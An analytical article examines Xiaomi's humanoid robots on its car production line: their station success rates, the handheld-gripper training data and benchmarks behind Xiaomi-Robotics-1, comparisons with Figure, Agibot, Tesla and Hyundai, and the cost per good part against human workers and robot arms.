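Trials on the production line began in 2025, so the robots took between two and fourteen months to reach 90.2% at nut loading. They seem to have learned the two new stations faster, reaching 90% by July, but the timing at those stations is probably looser, and Xiaomi was already testing a box-handling station in March.

辛 argues that the new stations prove the robots' abilities carry over between jobs, because each station posed completely different technical problems. But the robots would also be working at three stations if Xiaomi's engineers had solved each station's problems from scratch. For the covers, the engineers developed a new compliance strategy and a way of adjusting the grip. For the bins, they had to coordinate two robots through the factory's system.

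Some of this work probably carries over. The balance controller and the connection to the factory's software could serve any station, and compliance helps wherever a part can jam. Learned movements are more specific, since practice seating a nut on a pin doesn't teach a robot to hook a finger through a latch ring. In Xiaomi's touch experiments, the hand did much worse on objects it hadn't trained on.

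Xiaomi could show how easily its robots learn new jobs by publishing how many hours of practice they needed at each station to reach a 90% success rate. If nut loading took 500 hours and a later job of similar difficulty took 50, the robots would clearly be reusing what they had learned.

Lei Jun wrote in November that humanoid robots can adapt to different jobs without hardware changes, according to QbitAI. Even if that's true, the software still has to learn each job.

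### Recording movements without a robot

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, released in July 2026, is a vision-language-action model with the same basic design as Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The big change is in the training data.

Engineers usually collect such data by operating robots remotely. This is slow and expensive, and it tends to produce many recordings of the same few tasks in the same few places. For pre-training, the new model's first stage of training, people instead did everyday jobs with handheld grippers. Each gripper, known as a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), records its own movements, while cameras record the scene from the person's point of view.

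The recordings total more than 100,000 hours. They cover over 1,700 settings in homes, at commercial and industrial sites, and outdoors, according to Xiaomi's project page. The robot data for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came to only about 1,900 hours, assuming 30 timesteps a second.

There were too many recordings to label by hand, so the engineers automated the labeling. Their software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, described how the grippers and objects changed in each clip. Xiaomi reports that the labeling took about two weeks, roughly 300 times faster than playing the recordings at normal speed.

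These labels describe a change instead of giving a command. For example, a label might describe the right gripper moving a bottle from the table to the shelf, where the bottle ends up standing. The model then learns which movements produce that change. Such labels suit clips of equal length, which often begin or end in the middle of a job. If a clip stops with the bottle in midair, a description of how far the bottle moved is still accurate, while "Put the bottle away" would be a poor label.

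The 100,000 hours of data came from people holding grippers. Some of them worked at industrial sites, but Xiaomi doesn't say that its car factory was one. All About Industries was mistaken to call the hours "operational data" and to take the release as a sign that Xiaomi was feeding data from its own production back into its robots. Xiaomi may well train its factory robots on recordings from their stations, but those would be separate from this dataset.

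### From handheld grippers to robots

A model trained only on these recordings can predict how a handheld gripper should move, but it can't yet control a robot or follow ordinary commands. Xiaomi's engineers trained it to do both in a second stage, called post-training, using about 10,000 more hours of data. More than 7,200 of those hours were recordings of Xiaomi's own robots tidying sofas, sorting shoes and putting away kitchenware in real homes. Over 1,000 hours came from handheld grippers, this time with commands written by people, and the rest came from public robot datasets.

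To make the two kinds of data compatible, the engineers expressed each arm movement relative to the hand's current position and angle:

a = T⁻¹T′

Here T is the hand's current position and angle, T′ is where the hand should go, and a is the movement the model must predict. In one dimension, this is subtraction. If a person's gripper moves from 30 centimeters to 32 centimeters from a reference point, the movement is +2. A robot whose hand is 80 centimeters from its base can make the same movement to reach 82. "Two centimeters forward" therefore means the same thing for a person and for robots of different sizes.

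Skills that require fingers are harder to transfer. The 100,000 hours of training data come from handheld grippers, which only open and close, so the data contains no examples of how to coordinate five fingers. Xiaomi's factory humanoids have fingers and would need additional training to use them.

Xiaomi released the model on 5 August, along with code for post-training it and running it on a robot, TechNode reported. Other laboratories can therefore test how well it adapts to their own robots.

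### Does more data help?

The engineers tested this with about 20,000 hours of the handheld recordings, because they lacked the computing power to repeat the full training several times. They pre-trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that data, then measured how far its predicted movements were from the movements in recordings left out of its training.

Models trained on more data had lower error. With the two smaller amounts of data, the error fell at first and then rose as training continued. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Larger models also had lower error, but model size mattered less than the amount of data.

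Lower errors on recordings don't guarantee that a robot will do better, so the engineers also post-trained each version and tried it on real robots. The robots had to store shoes, pack bags, organize tables and tidy sofas. They had trained on these four tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

The robots succeeded 26% of the time without pre-training on movements. Pre-training on 2,500 hours of handheld recordings raised the success rate to 53%, and using all 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The improvement was greatest for shoes, where the rate rose from zero to 75%. This is good evidence that robots can learn from recordings made without a robot.

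Larger models did better here too. The versions with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. On shoes alone, the rates were 58%, 75% and 92%, which would match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the tests were that small, one or two lucky attempts could account for much of the difference between neighboring sizes.

Xiaomi emphasizes that the improvement shows no sign of stopping, but it is slowing down. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings, cut the failure rate by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. If every further doubling also cut failures by a fifth, reaching a 98% success rate would take about 12 more doublings, or tens of millions of hours. Practicing at a particular station is a much more efficient way to reach that rate.

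Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a model with 38 billion parameters that Xiaomi also released in July, generates more training data. It creates images and videos of robots at work, and it can turn one recording into many by changing the lighting, the background or the objects on a table while keeping the robot's movements the same. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 improved from 36.9% to 63.2% on difficult real tasks in unfamiliar conditions with the help of this synthetic data, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026). A factory could use the same technique to prepare a robot for changes in light during a shift.

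### Four new tasks from nine hours each

The experiment most relevant to a new station used tasks that Xiaomi had left out of its robot data. In phone packing, the robot had to put a phone and its manual in a box and close the lid. In printer refilling, it had to slide a stack of paper into a tray. In laundry loading, it had to open a washing machine, move a basket to it, put in the clothes, take the basket away and close the door. In box packing, it had to pick out five objects named in an instruction.

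The engineers trained each model on all four tasks together, first with 36 hours of demonstrations in total and then with 144. They tested each task ten times.

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours in total | π0.5, 36 hours in total | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours in total | π0.5, 144 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
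| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did better with a quarter of the data than π0.5 did with all of it. With 40 attempts per model, the gap between 75% and 40% is unlikely to be chance, but the success rates themselves are imprecise. For example, 30 successes in 40 attempts fit a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Results for single tasks are even less certain. The success rate for printer refilling fell from 70% to 60% with four times as much data, but that is a difference of one attempt.

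The comparison may also favor Xiaomi's model because it had probably already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from similar robots. That doesn't matter to a factory that wants to teach its own robots a new job, because the factory would have the same advantage.

Xiaomi also measured progress, which gives credit for each completed step. With the smaller amount of data, its model scored 96% for progress in laundry loading but finished the whole job only 80% of the time, so many of its failures must have come near the end or involved only one missed step. A person may be able to fix such a failure easily, but would still need to be there.

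Nine hours of demonstrations is little more than one shift. If a robot learned a factory job as quickly, a team could have it attempting the job within days. But with a 75% success rate and one attempt every 76 seconds, it would fail about once every five minutes. Raising the success rate for nut loading from 90.2% to 98% took four months, so most of the work at a new station probably comes after the robot has learned the basic job.

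### Why 57% and 98% are both possible

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has an average success rate of 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a test in simulated kitchens, and a score of 20.07 out of 100 on RoboDojo, a harder set of 42 simulated tasks. Both were the best results on record when Xiaomi announced the model. They aren't directly comparable to the 98% from the factory because they measure something different.

The RoboCasa365 result combines 50 tasks of three types. Some need a single skill, such as opening a drawer. The others need several skills, and the model has trained on only half of them.

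| RoboCasa365 tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 (previous best) | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 single skills | 80.2% | 79.4% | 39.6% |
| 16 familiar combinations | 57.1% | 48.3% | 7.1% |
| 16 new combinations | 32.1% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Average | 57.4% | 46.6% | 16.9% |

Xiaomi's paper also gives the average as 57.6% in one place, and Xiaomi's summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has the same discrepancy. The results for the three types average 57.4%, so 57.6% is probably a mistake.

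Xiaomi's model is barely better than the previous best on single skills. Nearly all of its lead comes from combinations of skills, especially new ones, where it succeeds four times as often. A robot would need this ability to learn a new job using skills it already has, but the model still fails at two out of three new combinations.

RoboDojo gives partial credit, so the model's score of 20.07 is higher than its success rate of 13.93%. It did worst on open-ended instructions, at 3.58%. It also struggled with tasks that require memory, at 6.56%, because in this test it saw only the current images. A robot sorting covers can manage without much memory, since the factory's software tracks which slots are full.

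A robot at the nut-loading station has had months of practice at one short job, in a place that hardly changes. In RoboCasa365, the model gets 100 demonstrations of each training task and then has to work with different kitchens and objects. Many of the tasks also have several steps, and one mistake can make the whole attempt fail.

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a robot will do at a factory station it has been trained for. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in just 4.58% of attempts at RoboDojo's precision tasks, but the factory robots running on it in March loaded nuts with a success rate of 90.2%. The benchmarks are more useful for judging how much a robot can do before it is trained for a particular job. By that measure, the new model is a large improvement, with an overall RoboDojo score about three times its predecessor's.

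### Half an hour in an apartment building

In November, alongside the eight-hour factory run, Xiaomi announced a trial of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in an apartment building for its employees. In an uncut 32-minute video, a robot on a wheeled base tidied three shared rooms and completed more than 50 tasks, or about one every 38 seconds. QbitAI describes it sweeping crumbs off a table with a brush and dustpan, straightening cushions, and putting away cups, magazines and microphones.

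The model planned all this with the help of an agent system that Xiaomi's engineers built around it. The system repeatedly observes the room, chooses a task, carries it out and checks the result. According to IT之家, the system planned the whole sequence, from getting the tools ready to a final inspection of the rooms.

The trial also didn't test how the model copes with an unfamiliar place. The engineers listed more than 20 skills that the building required and taught the model to recognize over 1,000 household objects. They collected hundreds of hours of training data, including recordings of people operating the robot on site, pushing it to disturb its movements, and taking over when it went wrong. That averages at least ten hours per skill, roughly in line with the experiment on four new tasks.

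QbitAI expects the robot's routine to transfer seamlessly to ordinary homes. This is doubtful, at least for now, because the routine needed so much local preparation. Xiaomi published no success rate for the trial and didn't say how many times it had filmed the sequence.

The robot could have finished 50 tasks even if it was less reliable than the ones in the factory. Without second tries, a robot that succeeded at each task 98% of the time would complete 50 in a row only 36% of the time. But in a living room, no production line is waiting, so the robot can pick up a cushion it dropped, and the final inspection gives it another chance to spot a cup it missed.

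### A hand designed from factory jobs

A robot's hands also limit which jobs it can learn. On 27 October Xiaomi presented a new hand with 21 degrees of freedom, 26 motors and 1,500 touch-sensing points. The hand used in Xiaomi's 2025 touch experiments had only six driven joints.

The engineers based the robot hand's design on the car factory's standard operating procedures, the written instructions for each job. They recorded 1,827 of the 2,579 procedures from 16 sections of the factory with multi-angle video and motion capture, according to 凤凰网's *小米公布21自由度仿生手* (2026). They used the recordings to work out how far each joint of a worker's hand moves and which joints tend to move together. If two joints always bend together, one motor may be able to drive both.

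The engineers then tested different hands in simulation, using digital copies of the factory's tools and parts. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved a stable grasp 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Adding more helped much less from 23 upward, so the engineers chose 21.

The 1,827 procedures the engineers studied make up 71% of the total, but the hand can't necessarily do 71% of the factory's jobs. The simulation tested whether the hand could hold an object, and a robot that can hold a nut firmly may still fail to fit it onto a pin.

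Packing so many motors into a hand also makes it hot. The engineers developed a model that predicts the motors' temperature 5 to 10 minutes ahead, to within 3°C. A robot on a long shift could use these predictions to slow down or pass its work to its partner before it overheats.

It is unclear from the accounts of the November factory run whether the robots used the new hand. If Xiaomi installs it at the existing stations, the robots will probably have to relearn part of each job, because a model trained to control one hand can't automatically control another.

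## How do Xiaomi's results compare with other humanoids in factories?

The American robot maker Figure has much better evidence than Xiaomi that a humanoid can do useful factory work for months. Its Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars at a BMW factory, while Xiaomi's longest published run is eight hours. But Xiaomi has published the success rate its robots achieved at nut loading, whereas Figure has published only its target.

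The Shanghai company Agibot ran more robots at once than either of them, in a factory that makes tablets. Each company chooses what to publish, so many of the figures needed to compare them on the same measures are missing.

| | Xiaomi, nut loading | Xiaomi, cover sorting | Figure 02 at BMW | Figure 03 at BMW | Agibot, tablet line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Placing nuts on fixtures | Putting soft panels in order | Placing sheet metal on a welding fixture | Putting parts in order | Loading, unloading and moving materials |
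| Robots | 2 | 2, plus a wheeled robot | Probably 1 at a time | Not published | 8 |
| Working time | 3 hours (March) | 8 hours (November) | More than 1,250 hours in total | Not published | Up to six days, day and night |
| Pace | 76 seconds per cycle (March) | Enough for the station that day | 84 seconds required, about 150 on average | Not published | Not published |
| Success rate | 98% (July) | 90% (July) | Only a target, above 99% | Not published | 100%, but only for telling good products from faulty ones |
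| Human help | Not published | None at the station | Only a target, zero | Not published | Not published |
| Used in production | On a working line | On a working line | Yes, for more than 30,000 cars | Still under test | On a working line, as a "prototype validation" |

### Figure 02's months at BMW

Figure 02 worked in the body shop of BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The job at its station is to take sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a fixture, where industrial robot arms weld them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the station had a cycle time of 84 seconds, which left the robot 37 seconds to load three parts. Each part had to be within 5 millimeters of its proper place.

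Like Xiaomi's robots, which loaded nuts, Figure 02 fed parts to a machine that did the rest of the work, but it also had to walk. Figure estimates that it took more than 1.2 million steps, or about 40 per car, whereas 辛 describes Xiaomi's robots as standing in one spot at the nut-loading station in March.

Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, totaling more than 1,250 hours. That comes to about 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, which fits Figure's statement that the company learned from six months of daily use. The total also suggests that only one robot worked at a time. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, so the robot probably spent the first few months on tests and shorter runs.

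Figure's totals suggest that its robot averaged roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84. It loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which at three parts per cycle is 30,000 cycles, one for each car.

The robot may have spent a lot of time waiting for parts or for the line to restart, so this doesn't prove that it was slow. The early months may also have lowered the average. BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (November 2024) put the robot's output at up to 1,000 placements a day and reported that the cycle had to be four minutes shorter to meet production standards. A full ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle would produce almost 1,300 placements.

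Figure wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to get through each shift without anyone having to pause or reset it. The company hasn't published how often the robot did either. People evidently did step in at times, since Figure says it learned from every intervention it logged.

Figure says the forearm failed most often. Engineers had to fit three joints and their electronics into a small, hot space there. For Figure 03, they removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Faults like this may take weeks of work to appear, so Xiaomi's eight-hour run could easily have been too short to reveal them.

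BMW has confirmed the main points of Figure's account. In a press release about Figure 03, BMW Group (2026) wrote that Figure 02 had supported the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months. It had also reported the ten-hour shifts in an earlier release. The robot did only a small part of the work on each car, though, placing three pieces of sheet metal, and BMW doesn't say how often a worker had to correct their placement.

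### Figure 03 and Xiaomi's covers

BMW announced on 25 June 2026 that Figure 03 would start sorting parts in Spartanburg, less than three weeks before Xiaomi reported on its own cover sorting. The two jobs are very similar. At BMW, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated train or cart then takes the trolley to the workers who fit the parts.

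Figure 03 also moves the trolley, which Xiaomi leaves to driverless carts. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot switching between placing thin-walled parts precisely and pulling a heavy metal cart along the line. Pulling a cart puts a large sideways force on a two-legged robot, so it has to lean and step to keep its balance. This makes the BMW job harder in one respect, although Xiaomi's panels may be harder to hold.

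Figure calls the work at BMW a "first demonstration". In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson said the company was still validating the robot and gathering experience, and wasn't giving target numbers for future deployment. Neither company's announcement includes a success rate or the length of a run.

The robot can work for four to five hours on a charge, and then a second robot can take over. Xiaomi's robots reportedly lasted about three hours on a charge in November, but they have already covered a whole shift by taking turns to charge.

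辛 wrote in July that Xiaomi was the only robot maker to have matched Figure 03 in a real factory and, based on the 15-minute video, that its robots stayed steady for longer. But a robot shown in a shorter video doesn't necessarily stop sooner. Xiaomi's case became much stronger in November, when its robots sorted covers for eight hours.

### Was Xiaomi first with flexible workpieces?

Reports differ on Xiaomi's claim to a first in July. A Chinese sentence can say that something happened "for the first time in a car factory" without making clear whose first time it was. 辛, like TechNode, treated the cover sorting as a first for car factories in general. A day later, on the same website as 辛, 钟 described it as a first for Xiaomi's robots.

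The narrower claim is almost certainly true, since Xiaomi had reported no earlier work with soft parts. The broader one depends on what counts as "long" and "flexible". Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts the year before, far longer than 15 minutes. The sheet metal it handled could bend a little but mostly kept its shape, which made it much easier to work with than a soft plastic panel.

Figure 03 is the more serious rival for the title. The thin-walled parts it handled may well have been flexible, but neither Figure nor BMW says what they were made of. Figure could also have run the robot for more than 15 minutes at a time before Xiaomi's announcement without publishing the result.

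By November, XPeng, SAIC, Chery, NIO and Changan were also working to bring humanoids into car factories, according to IT之家. To show that its result was a first among all humanoids, Xiaomi would have to know what the robots in those factories had done, including in unannounced tests.

The eight-hour run gives Xiaomi a better claim than the July video did, because eight hours is a long time to handle soft panels. Figure and BMW haven't reported a comparable run with soft parts. Xiaomi may therefore have been the first to show such work publicly, but the sources don't establish that it was the first to do it.

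### Agibot's 100%

Agibot's robots worked on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, China, from 23 to 28 June 2026. Eight of them loaded, unloaded and moved materials around the clock, with accuracy to within a millimeter, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). If all eight worked day and night for six days, they worked a total of 1,152 robot-hours, nearly as many as Figure 02 did in its whole time at BMW.

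That total is a poor measure of how long a single robot lasts. Running eight robots for a week can reveal faults that appear early in only some machines, but a part that wears out after three months would show up only in a longer deployment, such as Figure's.

The 100% success rate measures how reliably the robot told good products from faulty ones, not how well it handled them. A robot could identify every faulty tablet and still drop some. It is also unclear how much of the judgment the robot made itself. A perfect score would be much less impressive if a testing machine had already checked each product and the robot only acted on the result.

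Even as a measure of judgment, 100% means little without knowing how many products were faulty. If one product in a hundred is faulty, a robot that passes everything is right 99% of the time. A robot would have to identify about 300 faulty products without missing any to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

Agibot's vice-president Yao Maoqing said the robots were doing real production work, but the same article calls the run a "prototype validation". Both can be true, since a factory can test a prototype on a working line and still sell the products.

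Agibot has published more than Xiaomi about how long a station takes to set up. Yao said the first took about four months and later "replication" took one to two weeks. This is fast, but the word "replication" suggests that the later stations did much the same job as the first. Xiaomi's robots went from one job to three different ones in four months, so that period and Agibot's one to two weeks measure different kinds of progress.

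### Tesla and Hyundai

Tesla has reported less than Xiaomi, despite promising more. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, was confident that several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he said Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", as Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) reported.

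Electrek takes this to mean that none of the robots were useful. Musk's words could also mean that a few were, and he said that Optimus had done some basic tasks. But he was asked how many robots were actively performing production tasks, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*, and he gave no number.

Tesla has since started production on a new line in Fremont, California, where it eventually wants to make a million robots a year. Musk said on 21 October that the company needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice, because it lacked training data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, also reported that Tesla was still refining parts of the design and that the hand was one of its biggest problems.

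At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk predicted that Tesla would be making "a very useful robot" at scale in roughly the last quarter of 2027, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reported that deliveries to other companies should start around the end of that year. Musk has missed such dates before. None of these reports gives a pace or success rate for Optimus at a factory station, so Xiaomi is well ahead on published results.

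Tesla wants thousands of robots to practice a wide range of tasks, while Xiaomi has trained its robots to do better at particular stations. Xiaomi's approach can produce a good success rate much sooner, but that rate doesn't show that the robots could do anything else.

The South Korean car maker Hyundai is taking longer to prepare. It controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and has built a center at its factory site in the US state of Georgia to train Atlas. The center began pilot operations in June 2026 and was fully open by September, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 of the robots over the next few years.

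Trainers at the center currently teach Atlas by remote control. Its factory work should begin in 2028 with putting parts in order and extend to assembling them by 2030, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Hyundai has therefore chosen the same first job for Atlas that BMW is testing with Figure 03 and that Xiaomi is testing with covers.

Atlas has a practical advantage for long shifts because it can go to a station and swap its battery, which lasts about four hours, for a full one. It shouldn't need a partner to cover for it during a long charge. In November, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that Atlas was going to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests there. Hyundai's plans, like Tesla's production targets, don't yet show that the robot can do the work.

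### Why the percentages don't rank the robots

Xiaomi's 98%, Figure's 99% and Agibot's 100% are not directly comparable. Figure's number is a target, not a result, and the percentages depend on what each company counts as an attempt. Figure 02 had to load all three sheet-metal parts correctly for a cycle to count, while Xiaomi's robots probably had to get both sides of the nut-loading station right.

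If its mistakes are independent, a robot that places 99.5% of parts correctly would succeed in 98.5% of three-part cycles but only 95% of ten-part cycles.

Converting every result to a rate per part would remove this difference, but the jobs would still differ in difficulty. Figure 02 could be 5 millimeters off when placing sheet metal, whereas Xiaomi's robots have to mesh each nut with the ridges on its pin. Those robots reached 98% at one station and 90% at two others in the same month. A company could raise its best published figure by choosing an easier job.

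A fairer comparison is with the people who do the same job. If *S* is the success rate of the robots and *H* is that of the workers, the ratio of their failure rates is

R = (1 − S) / (1 − H)

Xiaomi's robots fail twice as often as workers at the nut task (R = 2), if the human figure is comparable. On an easier job, robots might succeed 99.5% of the time and workers 99.95%. Those robots would have a higher success rate than Xiaomi's but would fail ten times as often as the workers.

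Xiaomi deserves credit for publishing a human rate, since Figure and Agibot give none alongside their results. Even this ratio leaves out the cost of each failure and the robot's speed. A proper ranking would need different robots to do the same job at the same station, with the same time limit and rules about retries and human help.

### What does owning the factory give Xiaomi?

Figure's robots work in a factory owned by BMW. QbitAI sees this as a disadvantage because BMW is unlikely to share all its production data with an outside company, whereas everything Xiaomi's robots record can go straight back to the team that trains them.

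Access to data is probably the smaller part of the advantage, since BMW could share the little data a sorting job requires. BMW also says development of the robot runs in parallel at its plant and at Figure, so Figure gets to learn from what happens on the factory floor.

A supplier can't easily get the freedom to experiment across a whole factory. Xiaomi's team can test its robots every week, choose which station to try next and ask for changes to a fixture that causes trouble. It could also study the factory's work procedures when it designed its new hand. Figure would need BMW's agreement for each of these, and BMW would have to see some benefit in it.

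Xiaomi can also put up with poor results for longer, because if its robots slow down a station, it bears the cost but also gains the training data. BMW would bear much of the cost of a failure at its factory, while Figure could use what it learned there to sell better robots to BMW's competitors.

Tesla and Hyundai also own car factories, so owning one clearly isn't enough by itself. A robot maker can also find a place to practice without one. Figure planned to put its robots to work in 2026 on the line where it builds them, in a factory that can make 12,000 robots a year, according to Automotive Logistics.

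A supplier may also see more varied work. IT之家 reports that Boston Dynamics is in talks about training Atlas for aerospace, semiconductors and logistics with companies that already use its other robots. QbitAI points out that Xiaomi makes phones and household appliances as well as cars in its factories, so it could get some of this variety in-house.

Xiaomi's results are harder to verify than Figure's. The customer for Figure's robot has publicly confirmed the shifts it worked and the number of cars it helped to build. Xiaomi makes the robots, runs the stations and decides what counts as a success, so no outside customer can confirm the 98%.

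## Why use a humanoid instead of another machine, and what would wider use require?

For nut loading alone, an ordinary robot arm or a purpose-built machine would probably be cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid. A humanoid makes more sense if one robot can do many jobs that are too small, or change too often, to justify a machine of their own. Xiaomi hasn't yet shown that its robots can do this more cheaply than human workers.

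### The case for a human shape

Lei Jun argues that a humanoid can move to another job without hardware changes, which QbitAI gives as Xiaomi's reason for choosing the shape. When the factory starts making a new car model, a machine that can load only one kind of nut may become scrap, whereas a humanoid would need only new training.

The factory's bins, racks and walkways are also sized for people. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, extends this argument to the whole human environment in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) and sees clear demand for "a quick, universal helper". In principle, a humanoid can stand where a worker stood, and the worker can take over again if it breaks down. Installing a fixed machine often requires rebuilding the station, which makes it harder for a worker to cover a breakdown.

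General-purpose robots could also become cheap because factories would buy many of the same model. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) describe this as a possible route to widespread use. By contrast, a car maker may need only a few nut loaders, so the cost of designing them is spread over fewer machines.

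Xiaomi's trials don't test Lei's argument well. Each station needed its own training, and the hardware probably changed too, since a newer robot seems to have replaced the one from March. Xiaomi also hasn't reported one robot switching stations during a shift, which would be the most direct evidence for the argument.

### The case for an ordinary machine

Ito expects humanoids to complement the robots factories already use, not replace them. Prather and Keller agree, because conventional machines are faster, more precise and better at heavy lifting. They also consider a balancing humanoid ten times as complex as today's industrial robots, and say the return on buying one is still unclear.

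The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous despite the huge sums investors are spending on training them. He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor the current machines. The 98% success rate is some evidence against his claim about dexterity, since fitting a ridged nut onto a magnetic pin takes some dexterity. But the robots practiced with one kind of nut for months, whereas a worker can handle a new part within minutes.

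A specialized machine in Lei's factory uses X-rays and an AI vision model to inspect large die-cast parts in two seconds, ten times faster than people and more than five times as precisely, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025). Lei described it in the same interview in which he predicted large numbers of humanoids.

Nut loading also suits a specialized machine, because the nut, the pin and the location are the same in every cycle. A vibrating feeder and shaped jaws could keep every nut at the right angle. Legs add almost nothing, because the robots stand in one spot. Xiaomi may have chosen the job mainly because it is good practice for the robots.

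Cover sorting is a better argument for a flexible robot. Two arms with cameras and good hands help with soft covers that differ from car to car, but the arms could be mounted on a wheeled base. The floor is evidently flat enough for wheels, since driverless carts already bring the bins, and Xiaomi used a wheeled robot to clear fallen covers during the November run. Legs would be more useful in narrow gaps or on steps, but neither account of the station mentions these.

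Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, which summarizes the IFR paper, says that humanoids built for a dedicated purpose are much closer to deployment than general-purpose ones. Xiaomi's robots are the dedicated kind for now, which weakens the reason for making them humanoid.

### What does one good part cost?

A rough calculation for the nut-loading station shows what would have to change for the robots to save money. Here a "good part" is a cycle in which both nuts go on properly. Its cost is

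C = (P/L + M + sW + N(1 − S)F) / (N × S)

where P is the price of the robots, L their working life in years, M the yearly maintenance, s the share of a worker's time spent supervising, W the yearly cost of a worker, N the number of cycles a year, S the success rate and F the average cost of a failure.

Xiaomi doesn't sell its robot, so it has no published price. Sacra's *Humanoids need under $60K and human speed*, a piece of investor research, argues that the economic case often fails above $60,000 per robot. Two robots at that limit cost $120,000. The other inputs are assumptions:

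- The robots last four years, and maintenance costs 10% of their price per year for each daily shift.
- A worker costs $20,000 a year and spends a quarter of the time supervising the station.
- The station runs one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, or 94,750 cycles at the line's fastest pace.
- A failure costs $2 on average, which assumes that the factory catches nearly all of them before they damage a casting.

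The yearly cost is then $30,000 for the robots, $12,000 for maintenance, $5,000 for supervision and $3,790 for failures. That comes to 55 cents for each of the 92,855 good parts. One worker who loads both sides with a 99% success rate costs 23 cents per good part.

| Change to the example | Robots, cost per good part |
|---|---|
| None | 55 cents |
| Success rate rises from 98% to 99% | 52 cents |
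| Robots last two years instead of four | 87 cents |
| One worker supervises full time | 71 cents |
| Station runs two shifts a day | 39 cents |
| Robots cost $27,300 each | 30 cents |
| Robots cost $27,300 each and work two shifts a day | 23 cents |

The cost depends most on the price of the robots relative to their working life. Matching the human success rate would directly save only 3 cents, although fewer failures would also reduce the need for supervision. Failures would add far more to the cost if they often ruined castings. At an average of $20 per failure, the original cost of 55 cents would rise to 91 cents.

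If a station needs one worker to do the job by hand, and would still need one worker to watch robots do it, the robots can't save money even if they are free.

The Chinese company Unitree actually charges $27,300 before tax for a humanoid, having cut the price from more than $50,000 within 12 to 18 months, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. But SemiAnalysis also reports that Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability and that buyers don't see them as useful beyond entertainment and research, so a robot at this price probably couldn't do the work of Xiaomi's factory robots yet.

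Renting is another option. Sacra's *Low-Cost Chinese Humanoids Force Software Focus* puts the rent for a Figure robot at about $1,000 a month. If that included maintenance, using two robots on one shift would bring the cost to 35 cents, still above the worker's 23 cents.

Replacing worn-out hands could make the real cost much higher. He Xiaopeng, chairman of the Chinese car maker XPeng, said in November 2025 that robots wore out quickly when they tightened screws in factory tests, and that one hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years (gmt8press, *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots*, 2025). If "several" means three, a hand that replaces one worker on one shift has to last more than three years to pay for itself, before counting the rest of the robot. Loading a nut is gentler than tightening a screw, but a hand at Xiaomi's station would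 still have to grip at least 94,750 nuts a year.

Higher wages can make the robots slightly cheaper than a worker. If a worker cost $60,000 a year, a plausible figure for a richer country, the worker would cost 66 cents per good part and the robots 65 cents. If instead loading both sides in time took two people at $20,000 a year each, they would cost 45 cents per good part.

Lei's argument about changing jobs can be tested the same way. Suppose an ordinary robot arm with custom tools costs $100,000, needs $5,000 of maintenance and $1,000 of supervision a year, and succeeds 99.9% of the time. If it lasts ten years, each good part costs 17 cents. The two humanoids would be cheaper only if the factory had to scrap the arm and its tools after little more than two years and could move the humanoids to a new job for free. But a factory could keep the arm and replace only its tools, while the humanoids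 would need months of retraining.

### A robot that falls when the power fails

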